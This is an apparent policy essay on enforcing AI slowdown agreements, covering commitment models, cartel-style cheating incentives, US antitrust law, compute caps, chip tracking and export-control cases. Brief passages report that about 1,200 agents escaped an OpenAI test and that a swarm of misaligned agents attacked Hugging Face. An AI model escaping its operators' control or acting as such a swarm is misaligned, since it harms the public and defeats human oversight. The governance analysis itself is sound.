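*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds promises to the earlier model of racing teams. Unsafe teams still work faster at the risk of a setback, but two teams can agree in advance to be safe. The agreement takes effect only if both accept it. If a team accepts and then cuts corners, the other team or an outside institution can punish it by slowing it down. A team that refuses to commit can take risks without punishment.

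When the risk of a setback is low, the most successful teams decline to commit and openly take risks. When the risk is intermediate, the most successful teams commit to acting safely, keep their word and punish partners that break the commitment, but act unsafely towards teams that refuse to commit. When the risk is high, teams that never commit but always act safely do best. Han and colleagues prefer voluntary commitments, with punishment for teams that break them, to punishing every unsafe team, which in their model discourages risks that make the teams better off on average. Like the earlier model, this one leaves out harm to people outside the race.

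The results depend on how strong the punishment is and how much it slows the punisher. A safe team has a speed of 1 and an unsafe team, in the main example, a speed of 1.5. Punishment reduces the cheat's speed by 1, to 0.5. If punishing slows the other team by 0.3, to 0.7, that team is still faster than the cheat. If it slows the punisher by 1, the punisher stops while the cheat continues at 0.5. Han and colleagues found that cheats can survive when punishment is this inefficient.

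An outside institution isn't in the race, so it doesn't lose ground by punishing. But its penalty has to be large enough. Han and colleagues found that a penalty of 0.5, which only slows a cheat to the speed of a safe team, worked less well than a penalty of 1 at the intermediate risks where teams most need restraining.

No voluntary commitment that AI companies have made so far penalizes a violator by slowing its research. A company that finds a rival breaking the Accord can complain, but it can't impose that penalty. Han and colleagues suggest damaging the violator's reputation instead. The violator might then lose customers, but only if someone discovers the breach, and their model assumes that every breach is discovered. Teams that keep their promises also can't punish a team that never made any. They can only take the same risks themselves, and Anthropic gave much the same reason for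 dropping its pledge to pause.

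## Can rival companies bind each other to slow down?

Companies that will slow down only if their rivals do could agree to slow down together. In June 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow or pause development if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, according to Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026). A company in an assurance game would take this position. A month later, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, a harder game in which assurance that rivals will slow down isn't enough on its own.

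On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wrote that society might need "the option to buy time", but that competition discouraged each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). They did not call for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI backed the statement as a company.

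### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, Dario Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that companies should slow the improvement of their models now, though without halting training. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors (recursive self-improvement), and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents would do. He feared that such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

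His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer admits embedded evaluators to check what it does.
2. Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as verification allows.

According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, Amodei ranked the international agreements that the third step might produce on four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons at the bottom to a full pause at the top. A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei modeled on the SALT negotiations, sits below the pause. The higher levels need more enforcement because a government gives up little by forgoing one narrow and dangerous use of AI, but would gain a great deal by secretly developing AI while its rivals had paused.

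In January 2026 Amodei had been much less hopeful, writing in *The Adolescence of Technology* that stopping or even substantially slowing AI was "fundamentally untenable". He argued that authoritarian states would carry on even if every company in the democracies slowed down, and he saw no way to persuade them to stop given "the lack of any meaningful enforcement mechanism". Both of his reasons for changing his mind concern the danger of going too fast, which makes an agreement more attractive but doesn't provide a way to enforce it. In his September plan, he offers verification inside companies and asks for government help with the rest. He still opposes a full pause, which he called "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026).

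### Why a slowdown pact resembles a cartel

Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The blog Continuations goes further, arguing that every AI company would profit if all of them slowed down together, because businesses are years away from absorbing what current models can do while the cost of racing keeps growing. The companies would have the same motive as members of a cartel and the same incentive to cheat, since each would gain most by secretly training a stronger model while the others slowed down.

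In *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964), the economist George Stigler treated policing a cartel as a problem of information. Once members discover a secret price cut, they can match it and remove the cheat's advantage. But discovering it is hard, and often the only evidence is indirect, such as a rival winning more customers than luck would explain. Stigler concluded that a cartel that detects cheating slowly or incompletely can either keep its price close to the competitive level, so that cheating gains little, or confine itself to the parts of the market it can police.

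Suppose several AI companies agree to slow down for 24 months, and each is $200 million a month better off than in an open race. A member that secretly trains at full speed gains another $500 million a month until the others find out. They then resume racing, and the cheater loses its $200 million a month for the rest of the term. The cheater gains $3 billion and loses $3.6 billion if discovery takes six months, but gains $3.5 billion and loses $3.4 billion if it takes seven. So the agreement holds only if its members can detect a hidden training run in less than seven months.

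A milder limit can hold even when cheating takes longer to detect. Companies first give up the speed they value least, so the temptation to cheat falls faster than the limit loosens. Suppose a limit half as strict is worth $100 million a month to each member, but cheating on it brings in only $125 million a month, a quarter of the earlier figure. Cheating then pays only if the run stays hidden for about 11 months. Companies that can't watch each other closely may have to settle for a limit only a little below the speed they would have chosen anyway.

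Rivals may find a training run harder to detect than a price cut, because a company has to tell customers about a price cut and its rivals notice the lost sales. A company can train a model in secret and use it only to speed up its own research, which is what Amodei most wants to control. Companies already run strong models that they have not released. The law firm Holland & Knight notes that roughly 95% of the 1,200 agents that escaped OpenAI's test in July were running an internal research model. Outsiders also cannot tell a data centre that is training its own successor from one "answering questions about recipes", as The New Indian Express put it.

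Amodei's plan relies on embedded evaluators to see what outsiders can't. Employees might also help, because a large hidden training run needs engineers, and many of those who signed the July statement would presumably dislike working on one.

Elon Musk supported Amodei's call but thought research itself was unlikely to slow. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he said companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. This resembles Stigler's second option, since everyone can see a release. Withholding capabilities from the public would also leave companies free to use ever stronger models internally.

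In an essay, AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, doubts that any of this is so difficult. It points out that Altman, Musk, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all say AI poses a huge risk, and questions whether a pause would fail if the four of them agreed to one and worked out how to police it. A small group is easier to police than a large one, but an agreement among four competitors on how to police a pause creates a legal problem.

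### The antitrust obstacle

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". A court first looks for an agreement. A company that decides on its own to slow down, even under public pressure, has not made an agreement, so it runs little risk of violating Section 1.

Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds, including agreements to fix prices or limit output, outright, or "per se", without considering the reasons for them. Felstead warns that a coordinated pause has the form of an agreement to limit output, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

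Even under the rule of reason, a court might not accept safety as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called the argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", which assumes that competition produces better results. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies, since the possible harms are catastrophic and fall largely on outsiders. But a company's lawyers would still have to plan for years of litigation and damages of three times the plaintiffs' losses. State attorneys general could also sue, even if the federal government did not object to the pact.

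US courts also generally refuse to enforce illegal contracts. A company that caught a rival breaking an unlawful pact could not expect to win damages, and suing would reveal its own part in the pact.

Felstead identifies a conflict between making a pact work and making it legal. Firm commitments, duties to notify the other companies, verification and consequences for defection all make a pause more likely to last, but they are also the evidence a plaintiff would use to prove that competitors had made an agreement.

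The risk of a lawsuit also weakens reciprocal enforcement. Suppose membership in the example pact exposes each company to expected damages of $100 million a month. The pact is then worth only $100 million a month to each member, so a cheat loses less if the pact collapses. Cheating becomes profitable if a run stays hidden for more than four months, instead of nearly seven.

Some forms of cooperation carry more legal risk than others. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* proposes a scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models until someone has investigated and reduced the danger. In the loosest version, each developer decides for itself whether to pause. In other versions, the developers agree among themselves or use a common auditor, and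 in the strictest, the law requires them to pause. Felstead assesses the legal risk of each version. The next table adds information sharing and safety standards, and compares the legal risk with the temptation to cheat.

| Arrangement | Gain from secretly breaking it | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information about security threats | Usually small | Low if companies share nothing about prices or product plans |
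| Common safety tests and standards | Larger if testing is costly or delays a release | Moderate; higher if a standard shuts out rivals or holds back products |
| Separate contracts with one auditor, who can trigger a pause | Large | Substantial, though easier to defend than a direct pact |
| Direct agreement on a speed limit or pause | Large | High; possibly illegal per se |
| Pause required by law | Large, unless the penalty is larger | Low |

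The private agreements that most need an enforcer are the ones a court is least likely to enforce. Holland & Knight advises that wording also matters, because a court would view a promise to slow down collectively very differently from a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. Amodei's second step could fall on either side of that line. Companies might agree that a model able to break into software must pass certain safety tests before they develop it further. That is a safety standard, but if the tests take six months, it is also an agreement to slow down.

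### Guidance, exemptions and rules

The mildest remedy is guidance from the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce federal antitrust law. In March 2026 an article in Lawfare proposed that the agencies signal they would judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. Anthropic had already asked regulators for guidance, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). The agencies have since opened a joint public inquiry into collaboration between competitors, and several respondents raised AI safety. Companies can also request a business review letter, in which the Department of Justice states whether it intends to challenge a particular plan. But neither guidance nor a letter stops a state or a customer from suing.

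Existing safe harbours, which are laws that shield certain kinds of cooperation, do not fully protect a pacing pact either. Holland & Knight says the main one, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, gives only partial protection. The Act is meant to help companies do research together, whereas a pacing pact is an agreement to do less research.

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, have proposed a broader exemption. Their amendment to the annual defence bill, printed in the Congressional Record of 13 July 2026, would let companies coordinate to delay or limit the development, training or release of AI. The companies would have to notify the Attorney General in writing beforehand, and their only purpose would have to be reducing specified dangers, such as AI that helps make weapons or escapes its operators' control. A company that was sued would have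 to prove that it acted in good faith and only for that purpose, which could be difficult if the slowdown also saved it billions of dollars.

Ten days later the senators introduced a separate bill that Senator Jim Banks's office presented as a defence against Chinese espionage. Its press release, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), describes a safe harbour for sharing information about threats and coordinating defensive measures, and does not mention slowing development. A Google executive endorsed the bill because it would help companies share intelligence about threats and work on standards. Such support is easier to find than support for an agreement to slow development.

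In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year. In mid-November, most of the unnamed antitrust experts on a panel in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would be useful. One recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety, and another preferred guidance because agencies can withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a law.

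Other critics distrust the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that pacing would protect Anthropic and other established companies, because newcomers could not afford to meet the rules. These critics worry that companies would keep to a pact at the expense of customers and new competitors. They could be right even if members also cheat, as other critics expect. Companies might secretly break a promise to train more slowly but keep an unspoken understanding not to cut prices, since they can watch each other's prices much more easily.

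A government rule would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because a company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its competitors. Amodei prefers this approach for American companies. The American Conservative quotes him as calling regulation "the most effective method of pacing", since it reaches companies that are unwilling to cooperate. Because passing laws takes time, he wants companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime. His November essay outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi, 2 December) reports that he regards these as a minimum and opposes broad federal preemption, which would stop states from adding their own rules.

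At the start of December 2026, that legislation was still an outline, and President Trump had rejected the idea behind it. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump refused a slowdown in September on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The Accord that he and six companies signed later that month covers internal controls and audits, not the pace of development. An administration that wants faster development could still tolerate cooperation on security, but it has little reason to help companies agree to slow down.

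### Permission or enforcement?

An antitrust exemption would mainly allow the companies to agree to slow down. The exemption in the Schiff–Banks amendment is a defence against an antitrust suit, so it does not oblige any company to join a pact or keep to it. In the example, a member would still gain $500 million a month by training in secret.

An exemption would still help a pact indirectly by strengthening reciprocal enforcement, provided that members could see each other's training. Without the expected damages, each member would again have $200 million a month to lose if the pact collapsed, so the pact could survive if detection took nearly seven months instead of four. Companies could also write down the limits and let evaluators check them without creating evidence for a lawsuit.

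It might also allow contracts that a court would enforce. In the example, a company that hides a run for a year before its rivals discover it nets $3.6 billion. If each member had deposited $4 billion with a third party and forfeited it on discovery, cheating for a year would be unprofitable. But the deposit would not deter a company that expected to stay hidden until the pact expired, and a company accused of cheating would probably contest the forfeit. The others would then need a court willing to treat the whole pact as lawful and to decide quickly.

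A private pact also binds only the companies that sign it. If its members advance at half their normal speed, an outsider a year behind them and moving at full speed catches up in two years. A US statute could also bind that outsider if the company operated in the United States, but it would not cover foreign rivals. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be good, although the group's earlier plan put international coordination first.

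Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, answers that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. That argument holds if the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. But if Anthropic's June statement describes all the leading companies, they are in an assurance game, and evaluators who could reassure each company about the others would accomplish a lot without penalties.

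## What does a limit on computing power need in order to hold?

A compute cap gives evaluators something to count, whereas checking an agreed pace requires them to judge how fast a company's research is moving. But a party gains by exceeding the cap while the others comply, because more training compute generally produces a more capable model. Fear of catastrophe does little to offset that gain if the cap is well below the level of compute likely to be dangerous. Whether a cap holds therefore depends on how soon the others would detect a breach and who would respond.

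### Why chips are easier to govern than ideas

AI chips are expensive, specialized objects, and training a frontier model takes thousands of them, whereas a researcher can carry a better training method in her head or email it abroad. Chips are usually counted in H100-equivalents, each equal to the processing speed of one H100 chip made by the American company Nvidia. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, so 1,000 would cost about $31 million.

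Few companies can make advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors. Two or three companies make most of the fast memory the chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. An inspector with access to these companies could see nearly every new AI chip, although China is building its own supply chain.

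The data centres are easy to notice too. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts (MW) around the clock and has to get rid of the same amount of heat.

### Finding hidden chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from the principle that inspectors must monitor what any group of chips large enough to break an agreement is doing. Enforcers have three tasks: keep new chips from going to unmonitored sites, find existing chips that are unmonitored, and stop monitored chips from breaking the rules. As training becomes more efficient, a violation takes fewer chips and each task gets harder. Koopmanschap and Barten call the group size at which a policy stops working its "enforcement breaking point."

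They think enforcers can manage the supply of new chips for now. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored facility, and governments could halt production wherever tracking proved impossible. A factory for frontier chips would be too large and complex to build in secret today. Thieves would find it easier to divert a small shipment than a large one, but there is no set size at which tracking fails.

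Monitored chips are also manageable. Inspectors can watch them with cameras, measure their power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to check that the results match. If doubts remain, the operator can cut power to the whole building. These measures work however few chips a violation needs, though monitoring costs rise as more facilities become large enough to need it.

A limit on computing power is most vulnerable to hidden chips. The next table presents Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis of facilities of different sizes. The last column adds a new calculation of how long each facility would take to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, assuming 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, about 40% of an H100's rated speed at a common level of precision.

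| H100-equivalents | Power | What an observer could notice | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large site that is difficult to conceal | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on a building of this size | 2.9 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 289 days |

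Satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten take this threshold from a test of an automated classifier, which recognized every data centre above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four smaller ones. Aircraft can take sharper pictures, but these also show only the outside of the building, and a state can close its airspace.

Electricity records have a similar limit, because including smaller data centres would leave too many sites to inspect quickly. Between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 MW, and between 10,000 and 30,000 use more than 0.1 MW. If 100 inspection teams each visited one site a week, they could check 1,325 sites in about 13 weeks but would need almost six years for 30,000. The list of sites to check would also include cold stores, telephone exchanges and other businesses with a steady demand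 for power.

Sales records can show who owns chips without showing where they are. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A thousand chips, enough to perform 10²⁴ FLOP in a month, would be about 0.1% of those.

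In *Is a pause enforceable?*, an online summary of their paper, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a pause seems enforceable as long as a training run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. This assumes that nobody is trying to hide the facility. With deliberate concealment, they cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. The 10,000 figure also depends on one piece of open research, so intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. It measures the size of a facility, and a smaller facility can do the same training by running for longer.

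The size of the cap therefore matters as much as the quality of the satellites. A hidden site with 1,000 chips, too small for satellites to detect, would exceed a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in a month. It would need 79 years to exceed a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, the limit in two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. A higher cap is easier to enforce because it allows more computation, including the training of models that may turn out to be dangerous.

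### Two designs for a cap

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction. They drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) instead describes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of tools that governments could use to stop large training runs.

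| | Scher and colleagues | Al Ramiah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on training | 10²⁴ FLOP for new models; 10²³ for further training of existing ones | To be set and revised by regulators with expert advice; 10²⁵ cited as a common proposal |
| Below the cap | Approval and monitoring from 10²² FLOP | Licences for chip use; identity checks on large cloud customers |
| Registration | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, within 120 days and updated at least every 90 | Every high-performance chip from manufacture, with its owner, location and declared use |
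| Inspection | Continuous, with inspectors on site at first | Routine audits by certified third parties, plus surprise inspections |
| New chips | Tracked from the factory; production halted where tracking is impossible | Production quotas and export licences |

Some existing models used more training compute than the draft treaty's cap allows. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers have released many of these for anyone to download, and nobody can recall them, so the treaty sets a separate, lower limit on training them further.

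A register updated every 90 days would be too slow to protect this cap on its own, because a 29-day run could start and finish between updates. Scher and colleagues therefore rely on continuous monitoring at registered sites, and suggest that inspectors should be able to reach any of them in 12 hours or less from an airport with scheduled international flights. For unregistered sites, they rely on intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, which one party demands because it suspects another.

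Inspectors also have to distinguish permitted from forbidden work. The treaty would let data centres keep running existing models for customers, and a reader of *Is a pause enforceable?* pointed out that this makes monitoring harder than if the chips were switched off. Scher and colleagues propose powering down any chips whose use inspectors can't verify. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from both US and Chinese inspectors, so each country could block the other's medium-sized projects.

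Al Ramiah and colleagues' registry covers individual chips rather than clusters, which would make it easier to notice someone assembling a large cluster from small purchases. But they acknowledge that the international body running it might have no formal power over states. It would set standards and raise alarms, and national regulators would impose penalties.

### A cap that has to keep falling

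A fixed cap becomes less effective as researchers find ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If 1,000 chips take 29 days to train a model using 10²⁴ FLOP today, then after three years at that rate the same chips could train an equally capable model in about 26 hours.

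The next table, also a new calculation, repeats the example with a slower and a faster rate. Only the threefold rate is a published estimate. The last column shows how soon a project that needs 100,000 chips today could be done in the same time with 10,000 chips, the size at which satellite detection begins to fail.

| Yearly improvement | Time on 1,000 chips after three years | Chips needed after three years to finish in 29 days | Time for 100,000 chips to become 10,000 |
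|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 3.6 days | 125 | 3.3 years |
| Threefold | 26 hours | 37 | 2.1 years |
| Fivefold | 5.6 hours | 8 | 1.4 years |

Progress may not be that smooth. Scher and colleagues also cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. If another invention like that came on top of threefold yearly improvement, the 26 hours would shrink to less than four.

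After three years at the threefold rate, the same capability would take 3.7 × 10²² FLOP. A developer could train the model without exceeding the cap but would still need the inspectors' approval. After about 4.2 years, the run would fall below 10²² FLOP and need no approval. Small clusters that the treaty leaves unmonitored would also become useful. In the example, 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP today. Scher and colleagues estimate two years because they assume faster, less precise arithmetic. Three years of threefold annual improvement would cut the time needed for the same capability to 67 days in the example and 27 days under their assumption.

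Regulators can respond by lowering the cap. Under the draft treaty, the head of its technical body could do so immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. A country that had benefited from the latest improvement could refuse. Each reduction would also bring more facilities, including smaller ones, under inspection.

The other response is to slow the improvement. Scher and colleagues would ban research that makes frontier training more efficient and restrict monitored runs to an approved list of methods. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, and would check on them through interviews, intelligence gathering and whistleblowers. Such controls may be necessary for a cap that has to last decades, but they give up much of the advantage of governing chips,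 because inspectors would again have to find out what people know and are working on.

### Which tools are ready?

Some of the tools are already in use, while others exist only as designs. The table's estimates for tools built into hardware date from 2024 and 2025.

| Tool | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Usable now, without the other state's consent | Small or concealed sites |
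| Power records | Usable now where electricity companies cooperate | Many other businesses have similar loads |
| Chip registry | Partial sales records exist; a global registry does not | Chips sold before it began |
| Site inspection | Long established for nuclear and chemical weapons | Inspectors must know where to go |
| Location checks on chips | Demonstrated on H100s | Don't show who is using a chip, or for what |
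| Licences enforced by firmware, the software built into a chip | Within a year | Forged licences and tampering |
| Limits on connections between chips | Less than a year | New methods of training across weak connections |
| Tamper-resistant controls in hardware | Two to five years to develop, then more to install | Existing chips don't have them |

Inspection has the longest record. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union's successors carried out hundreds of inspections in the first few years of the START I arms treaty. Scher and colleagues offer these precedents as proof that states will accept such measures, but the precedents do not prove that the measures would work for AI.

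Location checks use the time a chip takes to reply to limit how far away it can be. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip answers with an identity that is hard to forge, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. Even if the chip is in a permitted place, a customer in another country could be renting it.

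Limits on connections between chips were meant to stop an operator from combining many of them into one large cluster. Al Ramiah and colleagues doubt these limits will stay useful, because Google DeepMind has trained models over connections a hundred times slower than developers previously needed, with similar results.

Firmware licences could arrive sooner than tamper-resistant hardware but would be easier to defeat. Under such a licence, a chip would receive an allowance of operations and stop, or slow down sharply, once it had used them up. Scher and colleagues adopt an estimate of two to five years to develop controls that could withstand a capable state trying to break them in secret. Fitting these controls to existing chips might take another one or two years, if inspectors already knew where the chips were.

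Detection tools can make up for each other's gaps if they fail for different reasons. Suppose satellite images have a 30% chance of exposing a particular hidden site, financial records 30% and whistleblowers 40%. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one exposes the site is about 71%. The true figure would probably be lower, because a careful operator would try to defeat all three at once.

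### What export controls show about enforcement

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and these restrictions provide the best available evidence of how well a government can control where chips go. On 1 October 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a Californian computer company. Prosecutors allege that he and others used false paperwork to send servers containing $300 million worth of Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Singapore, according to The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China*.

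One order in the case was for 27 servers at about $7.6 million. If the other servers cost the same and each held eight chips, $300 million would buy about 8,500 H100s. In a single data centre, they could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in three and a half days. Prosecutors say the shipments took place in 2023 and 2024, and NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* reports that the alleged conspiracy continued until at least mid-August. If the charges are true, the buyers had some of the chips for more than two years before the arrest. Punishment that slow would come long after a training run had finished, though it might still deter a dealer who fears prison.

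Other cases involve people inside the supply chain. In March, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer with diverting billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to China, and he pleaded not guilty. In August, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in a case involving 130 servers and called an Nvidia manager the "central figure", according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026).

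Prosecutions reveal only the smuggling that investigators found. Transformer cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. It also reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that enforces the controls, had so few resources that stopping the trade was almost impossible. The Senate has passed a bill to pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting fines, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. A tip that led to a $100 million fine would earn at least $10 million, which might persuade someone who handled the shipments to report them.

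A government can also relax the limit itself. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for certain chip exports to China with case-by-case review. The rule's text in the Federal Register limits shipments of each product to China and Macau to half the volume sold for use in the United States. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. That is roughly 100 times the estimate for the Lui case. None of the approved chips had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted shipments of its H200. Still, the approvals could have moved far more computing power to China than one smuggling ring.

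In November the government tightened the controls again, because Chinese companies could rent restricted chips in other countries without importing any. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre that gives companies based in China, or in certain other countries, remote access to more than a set amount of computing. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that amount at about 750 H100s. At the speed in the example, that many chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 39 days, so even if everyone obeyed this rule, it would not enforce the draft treaty's cap.

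The rule does improve detection. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule counts linked data centres together and makes exporters obtain evidence that a foreign data centre has checked its customers. If the data centre won't provide enough information, the government will presume that the exporter knew about the forbidden use. The rule also requires licences for most shipments to Malaysia and Singapore, the countries in the Lui case. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule can apply to chips already installed abroad if their use changes. The rule took effect on 19 November, too recently to show results.

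Export controls are harder to enforce than a joint cap in one respect, because China has not agreed to them and has no duty to help. Under a joint cap, Chinese police and inspectors would also look for illegal clusters in China. But if the Chinese or American government wanted to cheat, it could shield a hidden site from its own police, which an ordinary smuggler cannot do. Two separate questions are how likely discovery must be to deter a government and what the parties could do about countries that never joined.

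### Does a limit built into a chip enforce itself?

A chip that stops at its limit seems to need no enforcer. Its owner gains nothing by trying to exceed the limit, and nobody has to detect a breach or decide whether to retaliate. For the owner, such a limit is close to self-enforcing in Stein's narrow sense.

Even when a limit is built into a chip, somebody must design it, issue the licences and approve the updates. Al Ramiah and colleagues envisage a governing body that certifies hardware and controls changes to its firmware. They also acknowledge that a limit on each chip can't stop someone from dividing a large run among many chips, so regulators would still have to check how chips are used together. A built-in limit is better described as external enforcement that acts before a breach instead of after it. Much of the enforcement work moves to the manufacturer and whoever supervises it.

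A government can supervise a few chipmakers more easily than thousands of data centres, but a chipmaker earns money from the sales it is supposed to refuse. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026) reports that US officials have since found gaps in the company's checks on its customers.

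The supervisor and the manufacturer can be closely connected, as in the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and major Nvidia customer. Lau and colleagues recount that Commerce Department agents investigated Megaspeed for suspected smuggling for months, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then passed to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. The department put Megaspeed on its list of restricted companies on 23 November 2026, about a year after handing over the case. Nvidia has said it will require some overseas cloud companies to verify where its chips are.

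Congress could make such checks compulsory. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* describes a bill that would require location verification and require manufacturers to report credible signs of diversion. At the start of December, lawmakers were trying to add similar language to the annual defence bill. A legal duty with a large enough penalty would give manufacturers their own reason to enforce the limit, much as having to refund disputed payments gives a bank a reason to turn away a careless AI agent.

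China would have little reason to trust American chips that an American company could switch off, and the United States would have the same worry about Chinese ones. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest open designs that both sides can examine, while Scher and colleagues would let the treaty's council, on which both countries sit, disable chips whose use it could not verify. Either arrangement might reassure both governments about existing chips. But a country that can make its own chips could make some without the limit, and only inspectors in its factories could detect them.

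## How long can a pause between two rival states hold?

Hidden chips threaten a pause only if a government could use them to overtake its rival before the rival had time to respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) works out how much time the rival would have and how that changes as a pause goes on. Gan's model has two states, a leader and a follower six months behind. It starts when the leader's AI can do all the work of a machine learning engineer and ends when one side's AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to get there. Several inputs, including the 18 months, come from the AI Futures Project, and Gan presents them as an illustrative scenario.

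### A halted leader's head start

In Gan's example, a follower six months behind takes 12 months to draw level after the leader stops. The follower advances by doing its own research and by picking up knowledge from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. The closer it gets, the less it has left to learn from the leader, so it must cover the last stretch mostly by its own research.

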